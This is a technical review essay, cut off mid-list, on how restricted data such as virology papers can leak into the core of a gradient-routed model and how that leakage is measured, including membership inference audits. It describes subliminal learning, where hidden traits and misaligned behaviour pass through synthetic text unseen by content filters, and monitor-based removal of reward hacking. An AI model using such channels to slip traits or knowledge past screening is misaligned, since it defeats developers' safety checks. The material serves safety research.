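An active module is one of several paths by which restricted data can reach the core. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these paths, while others are only inferred from how the training algorithm works.

| Path | What it can carry into the core | Evidence |
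|---|---|---|
| Module on while permitted text trains the core | The module's effect on permitted predictions | Follows from the update rule; GRAM's sweep measures only later performance |
| Embeddings and projections outside the mask | Ordinary gradients from restricted text | Measured in SGTM variants, but not separately for embeddings |
| Normalisation weights outside the mask | Ordinary gradients to a small number of parameters | Follows from the update rule |
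| Restricted and permitted gradients added together | Ordinary gradients from restricted text | Measured in GRAM, with almost no change on removed subjects |
| Shared optimiser state | The timing of restricted batches, and in some designs the size of their gradients | Follows from the update rule |
| Clipping across core and modules | One scaling factor per step | Follows from the update rule |
| Restricted text in the same context as permitted text | Information that helps to predict permitted words | A related effect measured on fine-tuning prompts |
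| Tokeniser and training settings | A vocabulary and a few numbers | Follows from how developers choose them |
| Text written by a model that saw restricted data | Facts, or traits that no reader can see in the text | Measured for preferences and behaviour |

Embeddings matter because they can hold a large share of a model's parameters. Shilov and colleagues left them unmasked in the bilingual experiment because Spanish stories use many tokens that English ones don't. The embedding table has 50,257 tokens with 512 numbers each, or about 26 million parameters, which is 40% of their 64-million-parameter model. The usage example in safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, the code repository for that work, also leaves the embeddings unmasked.

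Their model uses the same table at both ends, to read tokens and to predict them. Let h be the last layer's output vector and p the probability that the model gives to some token. The gradient for that token's entry on the prediction side is

(p − 1)h if the token is the correct one
p·h if it is any other token

A Spanish sentence therefore slightly changes the entry of every token in the vocabulary, including English words. Deleting the module doesn't undo these changes. They evidently didn't teach the core much Spanish, since with 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the ablated model's loss on Spanish was close to that of a perfectly filtered model. But a high loss on Spanish doesn't rule out a trace of the Spanish data in the embeddings.

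The Wikipedia experiment can't isolate the effect of the embeddings either. The version of SGTM that left them open also left the down-projections open, had a module four times as wide and turned the module off for a larger share of the general articles. Any of these changes could have contributed to the extra biology knowledge it kept.

Normalisation weights, which rescale the vectors between layers, are a much narrower path, with roughly 26,000 parameters in the bilingual model. Strict SGTM masks the biases at the end of each block, but the activation-based method does not, for the same reason that it does not mask the down-projections.

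Shared optimisers cause a subtler problem. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m = β₁·(old m) + (1 − β₁)·g
v = β₂·(old v) + (1 − β₂)·g²

Adam then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v. If a mask sets g to zero but the optimiser still runs, m shrinks but doesn't reach zero immediately, so the core keeps moving in the direction set by earlier batches. With Shilov and colleagues' settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the core moves about 92% as far on the first masked step as on the step before (0.9/√0.95). AdamW, the version they used, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

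This movement depends only on when the restricted batch came, not on its content, so a reference model given blank batches at the same points would move in the same way. Roland and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each set of parameters its own AdamW optimiser and running only the optimisers for the parameters a batch is meant to update. They credit this idea to Shilov and colleagues, although the usage example in the SGTM repository masks the gradients and then runs a single optimiser for the whole model.

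More information gets through if the optimiser sees restricted gradients before the mask removes them. Ward and colleagues do this on purpose in their work on cheating in reinforcement learning. For the adapter they keep, they leave flagged answers out of m but include them in v, so that Adam doesn't cancel the change in scale that the mask makes. Suppose a parameter's gradients are about 0.1 on ordinary answers and 0.3 on flagged ones, and half of the answers are flagged. Then v rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and Adam divides by 0.22 instead of 0.1. Each parameter has its own v, so flagged answers can affect how far each parameter moves, even though they never contribute to its direction.

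Gradient clipping can link the core and the modules in a similar way, but only through one number per step, the factor that scales the whole gradient. Suppose one step combines web text for the core with virology text for the module, and the developer limits the total gradient to a length of 1. If the core's gradient has length 0.8 and the module's has length 1.5, their combined length is 1.7 (√(0.8² + 1.5²)). Clipping divides both gradients by 1.7, which reduces the core's to 0.47. Without the virology text, it would have stayed at 0.8. Adam would cancel most of a constant change in scale, but not one that varies from step to step.

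Roland and colleagues clip gradients at a length of 1 but don't specify whether the limit applies to the core and the modules together. This matters for a publisher that wants an exact guarantee, and clipping the gradients for each set of parameters separately is an easy fix. It probably matters very little for the biosecurity team, since the core can learn little virology from a single scaling factor per step.

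### Restricted text as context, and choices made before training

Training sequences have a fixed length, so developers often pack several documents into one sequence. If a web page follows a virology paper in the same sequence, the model can use the paper when predicting the web page. The gradient that the core receives from the permitted web page then depends on the restricted paper. Ghosal and colleagues block this path by preventing attention between documents in the same sequence. In GRAM, every batch comes from a single dataset, so labelled virology papers don't share a sequence with web text.

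Something close to this happens in fine-tuning. Developers often train a model on questions and answers but compute the loss only on the answers, so that the model reads each question without learning to predict it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models memorised text word for word even though training had masked it in this way. The paper suggests a possible reason. Let Q be a question and A its answer. A small update that makes A more likely changes the log-probability of Q by approximately

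η · ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

where the second dot is the dot product of the two gradients. If they point in broadly similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more likely. The paper offers this as speculation. Its mask also differs from the ones in a shielded model, because it removes some words from the loss and leaves every parameter open to the rest. But the result is a warning for any design in which the core learns from permitted words with restricted words in view, such as the kind of token filtering that keeps flagged text as context.

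Restricted data can influence the core before training starts, through the tokeniser. A tokeniser gives common strings their own tokens, so its vocabulary depends on the text used to build it. Shilov and colleagues used the GPT-2 tokeniser, which was built mostly from English text. Their English stories came to 466 million tokens, and the Spanish translations came to 718 million, 54% more. A tokeniser built partly from virology papers would give words like "capsid" their own tokens, and the core would keep those tokens after ablation.

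That vocabulary would show little more than which subject the developer had left out. For their experiments with real virology papers, Roland and colleagues used an existing general tokeniser, so those papers were not used to build it. For the children's stories, they used a tokeniser made for that collection. It probably reflects the restricted topics as well as the others, and the filtered models used it too.

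Training settings carry even less information. Roland and colleagues tuned the learning rates and batch sizes partly on the restricted subjects, but these settings come from two curves with two fitted numbers each, and four numbers are too few to encode detailed knowledge of a subject like virology.

### Text written by a model that saw the data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a developer uses last year's model, with its virology module on, to rewrite web pages that this year's core will train on. The new core could meet every condition on masks, modules and optimisers and still learn from virology papers through the rewritten pages.

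In the two-parameter model, if the module is off for every permitted step (p = 0) and a tenth of the permitted targets come from a model that has its module on and predicts t, the core settles at 0.9 + 0.1t. That is 1.2 for t = 3 and 1.4 for t = 5. Unlike in the earlier path, the core moves towards the restricted answer and gets better at predicting it.

If the rewritten pages contain virology, a good filter could catch them. But text can also pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect that Alex Cloud and other researchers named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes took on the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns. The effect appeared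 reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and the researchers also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Ordinary prose can carry such traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase existing text without changing the meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often. The effect appeared even when the text was unrelated to the animal or expressed dislike of it. Gisler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the content of training text can't detect this kind of transmission. A classifier that screens rewritten web pages for virology would therefore miss it.

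The experiments above transmit preferences, such as a favourite animal, and earlier ones transmitted misaligned behaviour. None of them shows that a student can learn the structure of a virus from paraphrases of cookery pages. A preference is a single tendency that many small changes in wording could reinforce, whereas virology consists of thousands of separate facts. For the biosecurity team, subliminal learning is so far a reason to be careful with synthetic text rather than evidence of a dangerous leak. A publisher that wants its archive to have no effect on the core has more reason to object, since even a transmitted preference would be an effect.

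The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. If that is right, a core trained from scratch without adapters would be at less risk. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the explanation may not cover the GPT results.

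In reinforcement learning, a model generates text and learns from it in the same run. In Ward and colleagues' method, the model generates answers with both adapters on, and the adapter they keep then learns from every answer the monitor doesn't flag. The adapter they later delete has therefore helped produce much of the kept adapter's training text. Cheating almost disappeared after the deletion, so any transfer of cheating by this path was small in that experiment.

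Synthetic text also complicates the choice of a reference. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, a language model that had learned about the restricted topics wrote all the children's stories, including those on permitted topics. The filtered models and the core trained on the same permitted stories, so both would have picked up any hidden trait in them, and a comparison would show no difference. To measure this path, a developer would have to train the reference on text from a writer that had never been exposed to the restricted data.

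## Does the core end up like a model that never saw the data?

Most published shields leave at least one path into the core open, so researchers have to measure how much the core learned from the restricted data. They usually compare the core's loss on restricted text, after ablation, with the loss of models trained on filtered data. Raw losses are hard to interpret because equal drops in loss don't represent equal amounts of learning. As Shilov and colleagues point out, going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. One team has therefore converted losses into tokens, and another has converted them into training time.

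### Leakage counted in tokens

Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all their English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the amount of Spanish a model has read to its loss on Spanish. They then found the point on the curve that matched the shielded core's loss, interpolating between the two nearest models. Their measure is

leakage ratio = T / U

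T is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the core's loss, and U is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the shielded model's training data. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, T was 965,000 and U was 144 million, so T/U was about 0.7%. A filtered model with the same missing labels has a T/U of 1 by definition, because it learns from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would.

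For the 64-million-parameter model, the ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was consistently higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better at larger scale. However, they don't state how many runs the figures come from, and they changed the amount of training data along with model size. The largest model trained on about eight times as many stories as the smallest, so its module had much more labelled Spanish to specialise in. U also grew about eightfold, which would have cut the ratio by the same factor even if T had stayed constant.

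A shield is designed for the case where the developer has labelled every restricted document, but U is then zero and the ratio is undefined. One alternative is to divide T by the total number of restricted tokens, labelled or not, which in the example gives 965,000 / 718 million, or 0.13%. If ablation damages the core so much that its loss is higher than that of a model trained on no Spanish, no amount of Spanish on the curve will match that loss, so T cannot be measured even if the core has learned some Spanish.

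Smaller amounts of damage also distort T. Ablation can leave Spanish words with probabilities that are far too low, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other experiments with logit calibration. After training, they fit one bias for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using both Spanish and English text, and weight the English loss 100 times as heavily as the Spanish loss. They left calibration out of the leakage ratio to simplify the comparison between model sizes, so the published ratios could be too low. For example, if each doubling of Spanish text lowers an ordinary model's loss by 0.2, an extra 0.2 of loss from ablation damage would halve the ratio, and an extra 0.66 would cut it tenfold.

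### Leakage read from a learning curve

The compute ratio of Roland and colleagues uses the learning curve of an ordinary model trained on all the data. They measure that model's loss on each subject about a hundred times during training and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reaches a given loss ℓ:

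steps(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

compute ratio = steps(tested model's loss) / steps(ordinary model's final loss)

Suppose α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.00. A filtered model with a loss of 2.05 then has a ratio of (2.00/2.05)^10, or 0.78. At these values, a difference of 0.01 in the ratio corresponds to a difference of less than 0.003 in the loss, so the measure magnifies small differences in loss.

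The ratio does not translate exactly into compute. Roland and colleagues lower the learning rate over the last tenth of training, which usually makes the loss drop quickly. An ordinary model halfway through its run has not yet had that drop, so a run planned from the start to be half as long would probably reach a lower loss than that halfway model. This matters less when comparing methods, because the same curve is used for all of them.

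With no leakage, the leakage ratio is 0 but the compute ratio equals that of the filtered models, so SGTM's leakage ratio of 0.007 can't be compared directly with GRAM's compute ratio of 0.77.

Cloud and colleagues used a simpler measure in their story experiments, the rise in loss on restricted stories when the module is removed. A large rise shows that the module held a lot of the knowledge, but not how little the core holds, because each method starts from a different model.

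### Filtered models and damaged cores

For the children's stories, Roland and colleagues ran every method three times. The table shows the average compute ratios with 90% confidence intervals. The last column divides the score on removed topics by the score on permitted stories, to roughly correct for how good each model is overall.

| Method | Permitted stories | Removed topics | Removed ÷ permitted |
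|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 ± 0.015 | 0.780 ± 0.009 | 0.81 |
| GRAM | 0.938 ± 0.029 | 0.766 ± 0.017 | 0.82 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.841 ± 0.023 | 0.692 ± 0.021 | 0.82 |
| Copies of a core, one fine-tuned per topic | 0.874 ± 0.013 | 0.722 ± 0.007 | 0.83 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 ± 0.066 | 0.840 ± 0.061 | 0.87 |

On the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.014 lower than filtering, which is within the margin of error. But if GRAM differed only in having learned something extra about those topics, it should have scored the same or higher. A lower score suggests that something else made the core worse, which could have cancelled out a gain from leakage. Two likely causes are ablation damage and the core's smaller size, since it had 1,856 MLP neurons per layer and the filtered models had 2,048.

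The frozen core and the copied cores help separate these effects, since neither trained on the topics it was supposed to lack. Their low scores on removed topics mostly reflect less training overall, and dividing by the score on permitted stories removes most of the gap with filtering. After this division, the three methods without leakage and GRAM all score between 0.81 and 0.83. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as unsure as possible about unwanted text, scores higher at 0.87, although its margins of error are wide.

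This is good evidence for GRAM, but it doesn't rule out moderate leakage. If the errors are independent, the corrected difference between GRAM and filtering is about 0.005 ± 0.035. The gap between filtered models and an ordinary model is 0.19 on the same scale, so three runs per method can't exclude leakage worth about a fifth of the benefit of training on the topics normally. The correction also assumes that any damage affects permitted and removed topics proportionally, so damage confined to the removed topics would still hide leakage.

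The stricter reference, trained with the modules in place but without the restricted stories, would share most of these weaknesses, so any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to leakage.

In a related experiment, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. The core's score on permitted stories stayed at about 0.88, while its scores on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly as topics were added. The researchers attribute the rise to each module having less text to learn from. It could also reflect the changing mix of topics, since some are easier than others to predict from the rest. The experiment had no filtered models for comparison, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

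### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on Wikipedia, with three runs for each method. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They converted each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to match it:

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
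| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they were trained with the same total compute on fewer subjects. SGTM's 1% is an extrapolation because it falls below the range of the four ordinary models that Shilov and colleagues used for the conversion. Compute was roughly proportional to the square of the number of parameters, so the smallest of these models, with 34 million parameters, used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest.

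SGTM did worse at biology than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues expected this because filtered models still learn from the biology in other articles. When the researchers compared checkpoints with the same loss on general subjects, SGTM still had a higher loss on biology, so general weakness can't explain the difference. They found the same pattern when they removed military history and warfare instead.

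SGTM seems to have removed more than biology. The SGTM and weak-filter models trained on the same articles about the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but SGTM scored 62% on these subjects, while the weak filter scored 93%. The module may have absorbed some chemistry and medicine along with the biology in those articles, or ablation may have damaged features that these subjects share with biology. In the second case, the very low biology score would make the shield look more effective than it was.

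The bilingual experiment has a similar problem. When SGTM almost matched a perfectly filtered model on Spanish, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was only as good as a 99% filtered model's after 80% of that model's training. It isn't clear how weaker English would affect the Spanish loss, so the near match does not prove that the core learned no Spanish.

### From children's stories to 5 billion parameters

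The 800-million-parameter experiment is closer to what the biosecurity team needs. In it, GRAM, filtering and frozen cores with adapters performed about equally well. Roland and colleagues ran each method three times. To make the scores reflect knowledge rather than style, they included general scientific papers in the permitted data, converted to text the same way as the specialist papers. Without those general papers, a filtered model might have done badly on virology papers partly because it had never seen citations and section headings like theirs.

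The 200-million-parameter test of mixed gradient sums is less reassuring. With the sums kept separate, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed subjects and 0.99 on general text, while the frozen core scored 0.61 and 0.94. Dividing the first score by the second, as before, gives 0.70 for GRAM and 0.65 for the frozen core. With mixed sums, the ratios are further apart, at 0.74 for GRAM and 0.64 for the frozen core. GRAM therefore did better on the removed subjects than a core that had never trained on them, even after allowing for its better general performance.

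Leakage is a plausible explanation, since half of the restricted batches updated GRAM's core directly. But a single run per method is weak evidence, and repeating the comparison over several seeds would be an easy way to check whether the result holds. If the scores include configurations with another subject's module or adapter switched on, that could also have affected them.

In their scaling experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the permitted data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens and kept the restricted data at 1% of that amount. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both methods as the models grew.

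Roland and colleagues think this happens because small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while large ones also learn specialist facts that they can't get from permitted text. The ratio also fell for filtered models, which need no shield, so its fall is not evidence of a stronger shield. Leakage is easier to measure at larger sizes, because the gap between a filtered model and an ordinary one is wider.

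In all these scaling comparisons, the removed subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The models in the paper's scaling runs kept virology, although Roland and colleagues' online summary describes the widening gap as one on virology. A developer who wants to remove virology has to assume that it would behave like the other three.

The evidence is also most limited for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at sizes up to 800 million parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. At 5 billion, they also kept the gradient sums separate for every method, which they had done only for the ordinary model at smaller sizes. With this change, GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model did better than intended on virology, because they had not reduced how often they sampled the restricted data. The change made little difference to removed subjects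 in the 200-million-parameter test, so the result on removal may well hold. Anthropic says nobody on the project has tested GRAM at the scale of frontier models. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, would affect the separation.

### Testing one fact at a time

Ghosal and colleagues tested individual facts rather than average loss. They took factual sentences from Wikipedia articles and had GPT-5 turn each into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible wrong answers. Their measure is

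truth ratio = P(right answer)^(1/n) / average of P(wrong answer)^(1/m)

Here n and m are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Taking the roots keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If a two-token right answer has a probability of 0.04, its square root is 0.2. If the wrong answers average 0.1 after the same adjustment, the truth ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. A model counts as knowing the fact if its ratio is above 1.

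By this measure, the NULL model with an article's sinks off matched the retrained model on facts that several articles share and on facts found only in the removed article. For the Harry Potter books, the match held for both loss on their text and truth ratio on 200 questions. Ghosal and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used for the retraining comparisons, so it is hard to judge how small a difference the tests could have detected.

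The way they sorted the Wikipedia facts complicates the comparison a little. They called a fact unique to an article if the retrained model got it wrong, and inferred if the model got it right. Some facts will have been called unique only because that run happened to miss them, and another retrained model would probably get a few of them right. A NULL model could therefore score slightly higher than the retrained one on unique facts without having a leak.

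In another test on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues increased the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250. The average truth ratio rose from about 1 to 5.8 with the article's sinks on, but didn't change consistently with them off. The sinks learned much more from each article, with no sign that the core did too. The gap with retraining was slightly wider when articles shared more sinks, which Ghosal and colleagues interpret as slight leakage into the shared parameters. If so, their test can detect small differences, but they don't report the precision needed to tell how small.

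### What an average loss can miss

Testing individual facts matters because the average loss can barely change even when the core learns something important. Suppose a virology test has 100,000 tokens, of which 20 name the crucial steps of a dangerous procedure. If leakage raises the core's probability for each of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0009. The spread between seeds, about 0.008 in the 300-million-parameter runs, would hide the leak.

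Shilov and colleagues looked at the losses on individual tokens to answer a different objection. A few extremely high losses might have raised the average while the core still knew most of the biology. After calibration, they found that SGTM had instead shifted the whole distribution towards moderately higher losses. This is good evidence of broad removal. But 20 tokens with unusually low losses among 100,000 would hardly change the shape of the distribution, so this check could miss them.

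Calibration doesn't solve this problem either, because it corrects only a crude kind of ablation damage. A single bias for the word "capsid" can make the word more likely everywhere, but it can't restore the knowledge of when to use it.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM and filtered models word by word and found that they struggled with the same kinds of specialist words. But the comparison covered only three sentences, chosen as illustrations, so it was not a search for leaked facts. A proper search would run several shielded cores and several filtered models on a large body of virology text and list the tokens on which the shielded cores do consistently better. Experts could then check whether those tokens contain anything dangerous.

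Better prediction also matters only if it helps someone with a practical task. Anthropic lists relying on next-token prediction, rather than testing such tasks, as a limitation of the GRAM work. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. So far, the comparisons with filtered models mainly show that the cores predict specialist text about as badly as those models do.

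### Decoders that look for what is left

A model can perform badly on a subject and still contain information about it in its internal activations. Cloud and colleagues tested for this directly in a small network that compresses each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, called the encoding, and then reconstructs the image from them. They used gradient routing to send digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16.

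They then trained a second decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half of the encoding alone, without changing the encoding. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 but the certificate can't, the information needed to draw a 3 is probably not in the bottom half. Over 20 runs, the certificate's average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4. For digits 0–4, it produced almost the same blurred image every time.

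| How they trained the encoding | Certificate's error on 0–4 | Certificate's error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with a penalty on large encodings | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, no routing, same penalty | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Digits 5–9 only, lighter penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows that such probes are easy to misread. The encoding there came from a network that had never trained on digits 0–4, yet the certificate could reconstruct them as well as the digits the network had trained on. The strokes that make up a 5 or an 8 are evidently enough to describe a 3. If Cloud and colleagues had found the same result in a routed network, it would have looked like a serious leak, even though a filtered network produces it too.

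*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, treating the safe and harmful training data as independent random draws. If a filter removes all the harmful data, the trained parameters have zero mutual information with it, so knowing the parameters reveals nothing about which harmful examples were drawn. But the paper notes that the safe data can still support the harmful task.

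The certificate also depends on the decoder, because a failure shows only that one three-layer network could not find the information, and a larger one might. The clean split depended on the penalty too, since routing without it gave an error of 0.32 on both groups of digits. When Cloud and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that sorts photographs into a hundred categories, the two halves again specialised, but accuracy fell significantly.

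The equivalent test in a language model would be to freeze the core and train a small decoder on its activations to predict virology text. Shilov and colleagues' calibration is a very weak version of this test because it trains only one number per token. A stronger decoder would learn some virology from its own training text, whatever the core contained. The developer would therefore have to train identical decoders on shielded cores and on several filtered cores, and count as leakage only how much better the decoders on the shielded cores predict virology text.

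## Can membership inference detect restricted data in the core?

Membership inference uses a model to guess whether a particular document was in the model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). It addresses a publisher's complaint about particular documents more directly than comparisons of loss, which measure what a core can do.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a document and labels the document a member of the training set if the loss is below a fixed threshold. Models tend to predict text slightly better after training on it, but this effect is usually far smaller than the differences in how easy documents are to predict. For example, a formulaic methods section might have a loss of 1.8 in a model that was not trained on it, while a table of sample numbers might have a loss of 5 in a model that was. A threshold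 of 3 would misclassify both. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks used one threshold for all examples, and calibrating the threshold to each example greatly improves the attacks.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, does this with reference models. The attacker trains many models like the target, some with the document and some without, and records each one's loss on it. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each group, which takes two means and two variances, and computes

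Λ = p(target's loss | trained with the document) / p(target's loss | trained without it)

Suppose the loss on a virology paper averages 2.90 in models trained with it and 2.95 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss on the paper is 2.88, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 2.5. The chance that the paper was in the training data would then be about 71% if half of all candidate papers were, but only about 2.4% if one in a hundred were.

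The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no test beats a likelihood ratio test at a given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces the model to one loss and assumes a normal distribution. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also describes an offline version that takes less compute and needs only models trained without the document. For a shielded core, filtered reference models can serve as these models.

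RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), needs fewer reference models. It divides the probability that the target model gives the candidate document by the average probability that the reference models give it, then computes the same ratio for many other documents. The score is the share of those other documents whose ratios are lower than the candidate's by at least a chosen factor. Hayes and colleagues note that RMIA can work with one or two reference models, but they found LiRA more effective in their tests on language models.

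### Why a few confident hits matter

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. An attack can have a low AUC and still expose a serious leak. For example, one that recognises 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everything else has an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of pure guessing. But with the threshold set to flag only 0.1% of non-members, it catches about 1.1% of members, eleven times what guessing would catch. A publisher with 10,000 articles in the training data could use it to prove that about a hundred of them were there.

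An attack can also have a decent AUC without reliably identifying any particular document as training data, if its evidence is slightly better than chance for most documents and strong for none. Recent work therefore reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less. The share of members among the candidates matters too, because when members are rare, false positives can easily outnumber them.

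### The record on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested several attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Duan and colleagues attributed this partly to training, which made only about one pass over a very large dataset, and partly to the text itself, because many passages outside the training data shared so much wording with passages in it that the two were hard to tell apart.

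Reference-free attacks have done little better since. The six that Wang and colleagues ran in 2026 were no better than guessing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) found that average AUC rose modestly with model size, from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.61 at 32 billion. Some of that may not come from training, because its members and non-members were matched on date, quality and vocabulary but not on how hard they were to predict.

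Reference models help, but training them takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them. Among models trained on each document once, the AUC showed no steady trend with size: it was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Repeating the data made more difference. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.744 against a 44-million-parameter model trained on half the data twice, compared with 0.620 against one trained on all of it once. This matters for GRAM because Roland and colleagues sampled their virology papers at three times the normal rate.

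Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the experiment closest to what a shielded core needs. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers publish the training data and its order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document of each pair to insert. The control was the developers' own run, which used the same seed and the same data except for the inserted documents.

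The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Compared with the twin, the retrained model's loss fell by an average of 0.0221 per token more on inserted documents than on their partners. The inserted document had the larger drop in 85.4% of pairs, so training on a document once does lower its loss on average. But the difference varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so it seldom shows whether a particular document was in the training data. With the twin as reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 and identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false positives.

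| Work | Models | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Six attacks without reference models | 0.487–0.513 |
| *OLMo-Detect* | 1 billion to 32 billion | Average of reference-free attacks | 0.56–0.61 |
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion, one reading | LiRA with 128 reference models | 0.547–0.699 |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, one reading | Attacks without a reference model | 0.517–0.566 |
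| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, one reading | Loss compared with the twin's | 0.767 |

Detection also depends on the type of document. Using a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv, with a 1% false positive rate for both. The average trace was about the same size in both, but the papers' scores varied more. Virology papers are probably more like the arXiv papers, which are harder to detect.

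### When a date or a topic fakes success

Some published attacks have scored far higher, often because the members and non-members were different kinds of text. One popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues recount that a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. It beat the best attack proposed on that test set by detecting how the writing had changed.

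Removing duplicates can cause the same problem. In one widely used test set, researchers discarded non-members that overlapped with the training data to make the comparison fairer. When a rare document has two near-copies, deduplication keeps only one if both are in the training set, but keeps both if they are among the non-members, because the researchers compared non-members only with the training set. The two groups therefore differ in wording, and Meeus and colleagues, in *SoK* (2024), found that a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these splits.

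A difference in topic is especially dangerous here because a shielded model trains on a whole subject. Banaei and colleagues inserted about 61 million tokens of arXiv papers. Other arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on, then became easier to predict for the retrained model than for the twin, by 0.042 per token. That is more than the 0.023 a paper gained from being inserted itself. When they compared 13 of these unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

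If a developer used last year's virology papers as members and this year's as non-members, the test could succeed on a core with no leakage, because the newer papers would mention new outbreaks and methods. Deciding by coin flip which papers to insert prevents this. Wang and colleagues offer an alternative for data that a developer has already shuffled. They save the model partway through training and compare documents already used in training with documents still to come. To check the split, they also ran classifiers without access to the model, and these scored between 0.490 and 0.505. The same comparison would work on a saved copy of a shielded model, after ablation, if some virology papers had not yet been used in training.

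### An audit for an ablated core

No one appears to have published a membership test on a gradient-routed model. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. evaluated their cores by loss and by fine-tuning. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) has a theorem comparing a simplified network with a gradient mask to a network that never saw one memorised sequence, but this is not a test of a trained core. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) attacks mixture-of-experts models by recording how strongly the router favours each expert on a given text. That attack would suit designs like FlexOlmo better than GRAM, which has no learned router to observe.

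The pieces of a suitable audit exist, though, and a developer could combine them as follows:

1. Prepare pairs of virology documents that appear nowhere else in the training data, matched on length and difficulty. Flip a coin for each pair.
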